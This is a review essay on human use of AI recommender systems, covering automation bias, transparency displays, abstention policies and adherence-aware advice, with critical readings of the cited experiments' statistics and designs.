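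Confidence information worked better in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias if they were shown how confident the aid was. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. Some reported doing this, which meant they also rejected the advice that was right. The same strategy would fail with the Recommender, because its "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not.

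### Explaining the rules beforehand

The first ship experiment seems to show a clear benefit from transparency. The students learned navigation rules under which a ship giving way should pass behind the other, which here usually meant turning right. In an earlier version of the task, published in 2020, the aid sometimes recommended turning left because that was safer or more efficient, but participants were reluctant to break the rule.

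For the new experiment, the researchers added the rule to the aid's algorithm and told the 72 students about the change. A recommendation to turn left now took the rule into account. The students followed correct left-turn recommendations 61% of the time, up from 48% in the earlier study. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, down from 85%.

If the explanation caused both changes, it did better than the graphs in the vehicle experiment. But every student in the new experiment received it, so the comparison is with an earlier study. The algorithm had changed as well as the instructions, so the advice was different too. The earlier figure is also uncertain, because the paper's introduction gives 63% for left turns instead of 48%. If 63% is comparable, students were no more willing to turn left than before. Pharmer and colleagues also report first that passing became safer and later that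 it didn't.

The positive result from the first experiment and the negative result from the second are compatible. In the second, both groups already knew that the aid considered the rule, so the researchers tested only the effect of adding a percentage. Knowing that the aid considers the rule also resolves a specific doubt, while a rating of 72% gives a student no reason to turn left. The second result still deserves more confidence, because that experiment compared two groups who received the same advice.

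### Showing the conditions around a decision

A display can also give operators the facts the advice is based on and let them draw their own conclusions. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this in two online studies with 90 people each. Participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided in ten scenarios whether to land a probe or abort. They made a first decision after seeing six charts of the planned descent, showing measures such as heat and speed. They then received a recommendation from an AI "Mission Computer" and made a final decision.

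Some participants saw only the charts. Others first saw three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some of these participants also had to answer a question about each screen, such as which satellite was closest to Mars.

In the first study, the AI was always right, so how often participants agreed with it also shows how accurate they were. Participants who knew the conditions typically made the same first decision as the AI in 80% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 60% to 85% for those who didn't (p = 0.0001). After seeing the recommendation, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. Participants who didn't know the conditions reached that level by changing their minds more often.

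In the second study, the AI was right in 60% of scenarios and failed in a particular kind of weather. Participants who knew the conditions followed its wrong advice less often (p = 0.0006), though still roughly 40% of the time. They also seemed to follow correct advice more often, but the paper reports no separate test of this.

In both studies, participants who received the context reported more effort and mental demand on NASA-TLX. Srivastava and colleagues also required some participants to rate each of the six charts as "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". Doing so tended to increase mental demand and frustration, and did not significantly improve agreement in either study.

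Two features of the design probably make context look more useful than it would be in a control room. First, participants without context had no information about the weather, which determined when the AI failed, whereas an operator with a recommender can normally still open the plant's other displays. Second, participants with context also saw whether the AI rated the conditions safe or risky, and that rating was always right, even when the later recommendation was wrong. If the AI rated the conditions risky and then recommended landing, the contradiction was a strong hint that the recommendation was wrong.

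#### Did context improve awareness?

The researchers say so in the journal version of the paper, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*. But they measured "shared situation awareness" by how often a participant made the same judgement as the AI before seeing the AI's judgement, rather than with a test like SAGAT.

When the AI is right six times in ten, a perfect participant agrees with it those six times and scores 60% for agreement. A participant who agrees with three right recommendations and three wrong ones also scores 60%, but makes only four correct decisions out of ten. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify directly that awareness had increased. The better first decisions in the first study suggest something narrower, that participants with context understood the landing problem better.

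### Context or an explanation?

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, used the same task to compare four groups, with 180 participants in all. One group had neither context nor an explanation, one had only context, one had only an explanation and one had both. The AI was right in 60% of scenarios. The explanation was one sentence that cited two or three of the charts as reasons for the recommendation. The data for the first two groups came from the earlier studies, so the researchers didn't assign everyone at random at the same time.

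Participants made the correct final decision about 70% of the time without help and about 80% of the time with each of the three kinds of help, which did not differ significantly. People given an explanation or context accepted wrong advice less often, but still accepted a good deal of it.

The explanations may have worked because of how the researchers wrote them. When the AI was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so a participant could spot the mistake by looking at the charts. The highlighted path in the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues revealed errors in a similar way. But a real recommender with a faulty pressure sensor might give an explanation that is consistent with its wrong advice.

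Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context is better than an explanation at preventing over-reliance, because people who saw only an explanation changed their decisions to match the AI slightly more often. Their evidence is weak. They report p < 0.0001, but the test statistic (F = 3.469 with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The test also compares all four groups at once, including the one without help, so it doesn't show that context and explanations differ.

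Context and explanations both increased mental demand compared with having neither. Participants also took longer when they had more to look at, although they spent most of the extra time rating the charts. They had no deadline, whereas at the methanol tank the pressure would keep falling while an operator read about the conditions.

### Experienced aviators

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student or an online volunteer, but in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In a desktop simulation, the aviators responded to warning lights, tuned radios, kept a moving circle on target and managed fuel at the same time.

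When the estimated workload became too high, the software either suggested automating one of these tasks (a voluntary *handoff*) or took the task over (a forced handoff). When the workload fell too low, the software either suggested returning a task or returned it. The transparent display had an extra panel that showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for a handoff, and gave the aviator some control over how the system made its decisions. The opaque display had only the switches. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations.

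Vogl and colleagues report that transparency increased workload and reduced awareness, and recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. Their own averages don't support the first half of this recommendation very well:

| Measure (average of the two handoff methods) | Opaque | Transparent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | 61.4 | 61.0 | 0.77 |
| Workload rated during the task (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.56 |
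| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | < 0.001 |
| Warning-light score | 65 | 67 | 0.001 |
| SAGAT: perception | 57% | 63% | 0.20 |
| SAGAT: understanding | 78% | 70% | 0.006 |
| SAGAT: anticipation | 29% | 63% | < 0.001 |

The aviators did not rate their workload differently with the two displays. The reported increase in workload is in a composite of ten measures, several of them performance scores. Only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly on their own, and both were better with the transparent display. Before the analysis, the researchers reversed the sign of their performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload, and they may have lost track of the direction afterwards. The same kind of problem affects anticipation, which they describe as better with opaque displays although the average score was more than twice as high with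 transparent ones.

Understanding was somewhat worse with the transparent display, so the result for awareness is mixed. It is also harder to interpret because pilots could answer two of the SAGAT questions without knowing much about the state of the simulated aircraft. One, about understanding, asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and the other, about anticipation, asked how many seconds remained until the next workload rating.

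The evidence for voluntary handoffs is better. With voluntary handoffs, aviators scored about 84% on the understanding questions, compared with 64% with forced ones, and their radio scores were also much higher. But someone who has just switched on the automation should find it easier to remember which tasks it took over. Perception scores were lower with voluntary handoffs (56% compared with 64%), so letting aviators decide didn't improve every kind of awareness.

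The experiment didn't measure whether the aviators followed good suggestions and rejected bad ones. It is also quite different from the other experiments, because the extra panel showed reasons for reassigning a task, not for a diagnosis or a control setting.

Tatasciore and colleagues mention other studies with experts in nuclear plant control, ship navigation, soldier manoeuvring and the supervision of automated driving. These studies generally found that transparency improved performance. But the experts were often supervising automation and stepping in when necessary, rather than deciding whether to accept one suggestion after another.

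### What makes errors easier to catch

People rejected wrong advice more often when the display showed something they could compare it with. In the landing task, they could compare it with the weather or a chart that contradicted the recommendation, and in the RoboLeader experiment, with the stated reason for a detour. Participants in the vehicle experiment had the map in both conditions, so the graphs added a way to check the advice but no new facts to check it against. For the methanol tank, this suggests that showing the measured nitrogen flow next to the diagnosis "nitrogen supply failed" would be more useful than showing a confidence rating of 87%.

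The effect on workload probably depends on whether a display replaces work or adds to it. The vehicle graphs spared participants mental arithmetic, and workload fell. The screens about Mars gave participants more to read and judge, and mental demand rose. An operator who rejects more wrong advice because of a display that adds work may therefore have lower adherence, a higher workload and better awareness, though none of these experiments measured all three.

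| Experiment and display | Right advice followed more? | Wrong advice followed less? | Higher workload? | Better understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues: calculation | Yes | No | No, slightly lower | Not measured |
| Tatasciore and colleagues: confidence label | No | No | No | Not measured |
| Pharmer and colleagues, experiment 1: rules explained beforehand | Possibly, but no control group | Possibly, but no control group | Not measured | Not measured |
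| Pharmer and colleagues, experiment 2: confidence percentage | No | No | Not measured | Not measured |
| Srivastava and colleagues, study 1: context, AI always right | No, but first decisions were better | No wrong advice | Yes | Not tested directly |
| Srivastava and colleagues, study 2: context, AI 60% right | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Not tested directly |
| Srivastava and Feigh: one-sentence explanation | Perhaps | Probably | Yes, mental demand | Not tested directly |
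| Vogl and colleagues: workload estimate and thresholds | Not measured | Not measured | Not in the aviators' ratings | Anticipation better, understanding worse |

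## Should a system advise less often, or plan for being overridden?

Every suggestion takes effort to read and judge, so a recommender may help more by giving no advice when it has little to add, which researchers call *abstention*. It can also keep advising but choose suggestions that still work reasonably well if the operator follows only some of them.

### When is a suggestion worth giving?

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a person's decision only by contradicting it, and that contradictions take time to resolve. They propose giving advice only when the expected benefit exceeds this cost. For a choice between two options, their rule amounts to advising if

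p × (2q − 1) × cost of a mistake > cost of resolving the disagreement

where q is the probability that the system is right when the two disagree, and p is the probability that the person accepts its advice.

Suppose a mistake loses 100 points and a disagreement loses 5. Advice with a q of 0.8 and a p of 0.5 has an expected benefit of 30 points, so the system should give it. With a q of 0.55 and a p of 0.4, the benefit is only 4 points, so the system should abstain. It should also abstain if q is 0.8 but the person accepts such advice only 5% of the time, because the benefit is then 3 points. If a mistake lost 10,000 points instead, the same rarely accepted advice would have an expected benefit of 300 points and be worth giving.

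The rule doesn't account for what operators conclude when they get no advice. An operator at the methanol tank may take an empty suggestion box to mean that all is well, when the recommender has abstained because it can't identify the fault. The control room's display would need to distinguish those two situations.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

In their personal finance experiment published in October 2026, Wolczynski and colleagues tested how an AI's abstention affects people's response to its later advice. Each participant made eight decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each one, they answered, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. Two of the four or five options in each task were good, so the AI could disagree with a good answer and still be right.

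For one group, the AI advised on every task. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two tasks, which a computer picked at random from the third to the sixth. This group had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help. On the last two tasks, both groups received good advice that contradicted their first answer, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it. These are the results for the 455 people in the analysis:

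| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Later advice accepted, self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Later advice accepted, everyone else | 73% | 68% |
| Cognitive burden (1–5), self-rated experts | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Cognitive burden (1–5), everyone else | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The 115 "experts" were the people who rated their own financial skills highest. Abstention affected their acceptance of advice differently from everyone else's (p = 0.016), but the 5-point drop among the others could easily be due to chance. People's actual accuracy didn't predict how they responded to abstention.

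Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. Before the tasks that differed between the groups, experts whose first answer was wrong accepted advice about equally often in both (61% with the abstaining AI and 57% with the other). Afterwards, they accepted it 67% of the time with the abstaining AI and 41% with the other.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to a lighter cognitive burden, meaning the mental demand that people reported at the end. But they estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the higher acceptance among self-rated experts, out of a total difference of 15. People who had stopped caring about the advice may also have remembered it as more of a burden.

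On the two tasks where one AI abstained, the AI it was compared with recommended whichever good option the participant hadn't chosen, so it contradicted even people who were already right. Some of abstention's benefit may come from sparing people these needless contradictions. The researchers found no sign that the number of disagreements explained the result, but they had few self-rated experts to check this with.

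They also excluded 145 of the 600 people they recruited, some for misunderstanding their group's instructions. That left 213 people with the AI that always advised and 242 with the one that abstained. The exclusions may therefore have affected the groups unequally, although both groups had similar expertise, confidence and accuracy at the start.

The advice was always right, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people reject wrong advice. The withheld advice would have been right too, and later acceptance doesn't measure what people lost by not seeing it. If the result holds in control rooms, a confident veteran might do better with fewer suggestions than a trainee gets. But since the effect depended on confidence, not skill, a plant could withhold advice from operators who are confident and wrong.

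### Learning when to show help

In that experiment, chance determined when the AI abstained. A real system needs a rule, and in September 2026 Giacchetta and colleagues published one that a computer learns from data. For each case it estimates the *value of information*:

value of information = chance of error without help − chance of error with help

The policy shows help for the cases with the highest values, up to a budget, and never for a case with a negative value. If five cases have values of 0.20, 0.10, 0.02, −0.05 and −0.10 and the budget is two, it shows help for the first two. With a budget of four, it shows help for only the first three. The values are estimated from different people who judged the same cases with and without help.

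The researchers used two tasks. In one, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent with the help of a computer model's answer. In the other, they sorted noisy images into 16 categories with the help of a list of likely categories.

In existing data on the emails, people were right about 79% of the time without help and 76% when they always had it. Showing help only where the policy recommended it, in at most 30% of cases, raised accuracy to about 81%. For the images, constant help raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the policy added at most one percentage point to that. Help is not always useful on hard cases, and on the emails a simpler policy, which showed help whenever a model's confidence in its answer was low, never beat giving no help.

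Giacchetta and colleagues then ran two new studies with 545 people in total. Each person judged 20 items and could get help on at most 6 or 14 of them. Some people chose when to ask for help, while the policy determined when others received it.

| | Accuracy | Answers that matched the help | Accuracy if the policy's help always decided the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, person asked | 83% | 96% | |
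| Emails, policy decided | 82% | 85% | 85% |
| Images, person asked | 77% | 93% | |
| Images, policy decided | 80% | 91% | 82% |

The policy did better than people's own choices on the images (p = 0.025), but not on the emails, where people followed its help less often than help they had asked for. To estimate the effect of people not following the policy's help, the researchers replaced people's answers with the model's wherever the policy had shown help. Accuracy rose by about 3 points on the emails (p = 0.004). It rose by about 2 points on the images, where people had mostly followed the help, but this was just short of significance.

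The studies don't show that unrequested help makes people less willing to listen. The researchers suggest that people may value help more when they have chosen it, but people who ask for help are probably unsure of their answer, so they would be more willing to follow advice anyway. Answers that match the advice also include those that people would have given without it.

Letting operators ask would avoid unwanted suggestions altogether. The drawback is that an operator who hasn't noticed the pressure falling won't ask about it.

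### Choosing advice that survives an override

Designers usually have a recommender calculate the plan that would be best if the operator carried out all of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, show that this can be the wrong plan to recommend. In their basic model, the operator follows each suggestion with probability θ (theta) and otherwise acts out of habit:

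actual behaviour = θ × recommended plan + (1 − θ) × habit

Suppose a recommender can choose between two plans. One is worth 10 if the operator follows two suggestions in a row, and the other is worth 6 if the operator follows a single suggestion. Otherwise, either plan is worth nothing. If the operator follows each suggestion with independent probability θ, the expected values are 10θ² for the two-step plan and 6θ for the one-step plan.

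| θ | Two-step plan | One-step plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

The two-step plan is better only if θ is above 0.6. Below that, too many operators drop out halfway.

Following only the first suggestion can also do harm. If it led to a loss of 5, the two-step plan would be worth 10θ² − 5θ(1 − θ). The two-step plan would beat the one-step plan only if θ were above about 0.73, and it would be worse than giving no advice if θ were below 0.33.

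Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct a similar case, in which the advice leads people into a situation that their habits handle badly. With the values they use for their graph, people earn 0.5 by habit alone, 0.55 if they follow the recommended plan completely, and only 0.275 if they follow it half the time.

The loss from ignoring overrides depends on what people do by habit. In a simulated maintenance problem where people's habit was never to repair a machine, advice that ignored overrides earned up to 13% less than better-chosen advice, though there was no loss when θ was at least 0.88. In a simulated medical problem, the largest loss ranged from almost zero to 6.5%, depending on the dose that doctors habitually gave.

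Some evidence also comes from real work. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2022 study by Sun and colleagues in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers often overrode the software's choice of box. Sun's team changed the recommendation for orders where an override was likely, and overrides fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) combine this approach with the option to give no advice and leave the decision to the person. Each suggestion carries a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 1 in the example above (where stopping halfway does no harm), the one-step plan is worth 6θ − 1. The two-step plan is worth 10θ² − θ − 1 if the system makes the second suggestion only after the operator follows the first. The system should then give no advice when θ is below about 0.17, recommend the one-step plan between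 0.17 and 0.7, and recommend the two-step plan above 0.7.

### Is θ really fixed?

The calculation treats θ as a constant that applies separately to each suggestion. If half of all operators follow every suggestion and the other half follow none, the average θ is 0.5, but the two-step plan is worth 5 on average and the one-step plan is worth 3. The formula gives only 2.5 for the two-step plan, so the system would wrongly choose the one-step plan. A plant therefore needs to know how adherence varies between operators as well as its average.

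Adherence also varies with the situation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that doctors may override more when a patient is critically ill, and that people are more likely to accept advice close to their usual practice. They extend the model to give each situation and action its own θ.

Workload may also affect which plan is better. In Daly's experiment, people who had been warned about the recommendations accepted 42% of them under a low task load and 62% under a high one. If these rates applied to the two plans, the one-step plan would be better under a low load and the two-step plan slightly better under a high one.

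Advice can itself change how often people follow it, which is harder to allow for. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts accepted less advice when it came every time. Two models of patients following treatment recommendations include effects of this type. In *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025), following a recommendation reduces the patient's willingness to follow the next one, but that willingness recovers over time. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick and Carpenter, 2026) lets both the recommendations and past adherence affect later adherence. Operators may differ from patients, but the effect could easily change which plan is best. With a constant θ of 0.7, the two-step plan is worth 4.9 and the one-step plan 4.2. If following the first suggestion lowers the chance of following the second to 0.5, the two-step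 plan is worth only 3.5.

A system could try to learn θ during use, but when its suggestion matches the operator's habit, it can't distinguish following the suggestion from acting out of habit. A system that stops advising people who ignore it will also never detect when they become willing to follow its advice.

When θ is uncertain, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose planning for its lowest plausible value. This protects against the worst case but makes the system too cautious. If θ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, for example, the system recommends the one-step plan and gives up 1.6 points whenever the true value is 0.8.

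### Does this hide the best option?

The system shows an operator with an estimated θ of 0.5 the plan worth 6 and may never show them the one worth 10. The operator is responsible for the decision, but the system has removed the best option because of a prediction about what they will do. If that prediction is wrong and the operator would have carried out both steps, they lose 4 points.

This problem is sharper for the system in *The Value of AI Advice*, which learns to give advice that is accurate enough and convincing to the particular person. The confidence it displays reflects how often the underlying rule was right in past data, so the system doesn't have to mislead anyone. Still, the advice a person sees depends partly on what that person tends to accept.

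One reply is that the aim is better results, not more obedience, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet say of their own work. If operators often stop halfway through the ideal plan, recommending it gives worse results on average. This is a good argument for accounting for overrides, but it doesn't justify keeping the ideal plan secret.

The system could show both plans, much as GridOptions does for power grids, and state the condition: "worth 10 if you complete both steps, otherwise choose the one worth 6". This gives operators more to read, which matters when a tank is losing pressure, so a plant might show the second plan only when they have time to read it.

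The system could also ask operators beforehand whether they are willing to carry out both steps. Those who agree would get the two-step plan and the rest the one-step plan, so the system would depend less on a guess about θ. Some would agree and then stop halfway, but an operator's answer would probably still be more informative than an average over all operators.

Adherence rate is a poor measure of a recommender with either approach, because a system that always recommended what operators were going to do anyway would have perfect adherence and no effect on the plant.
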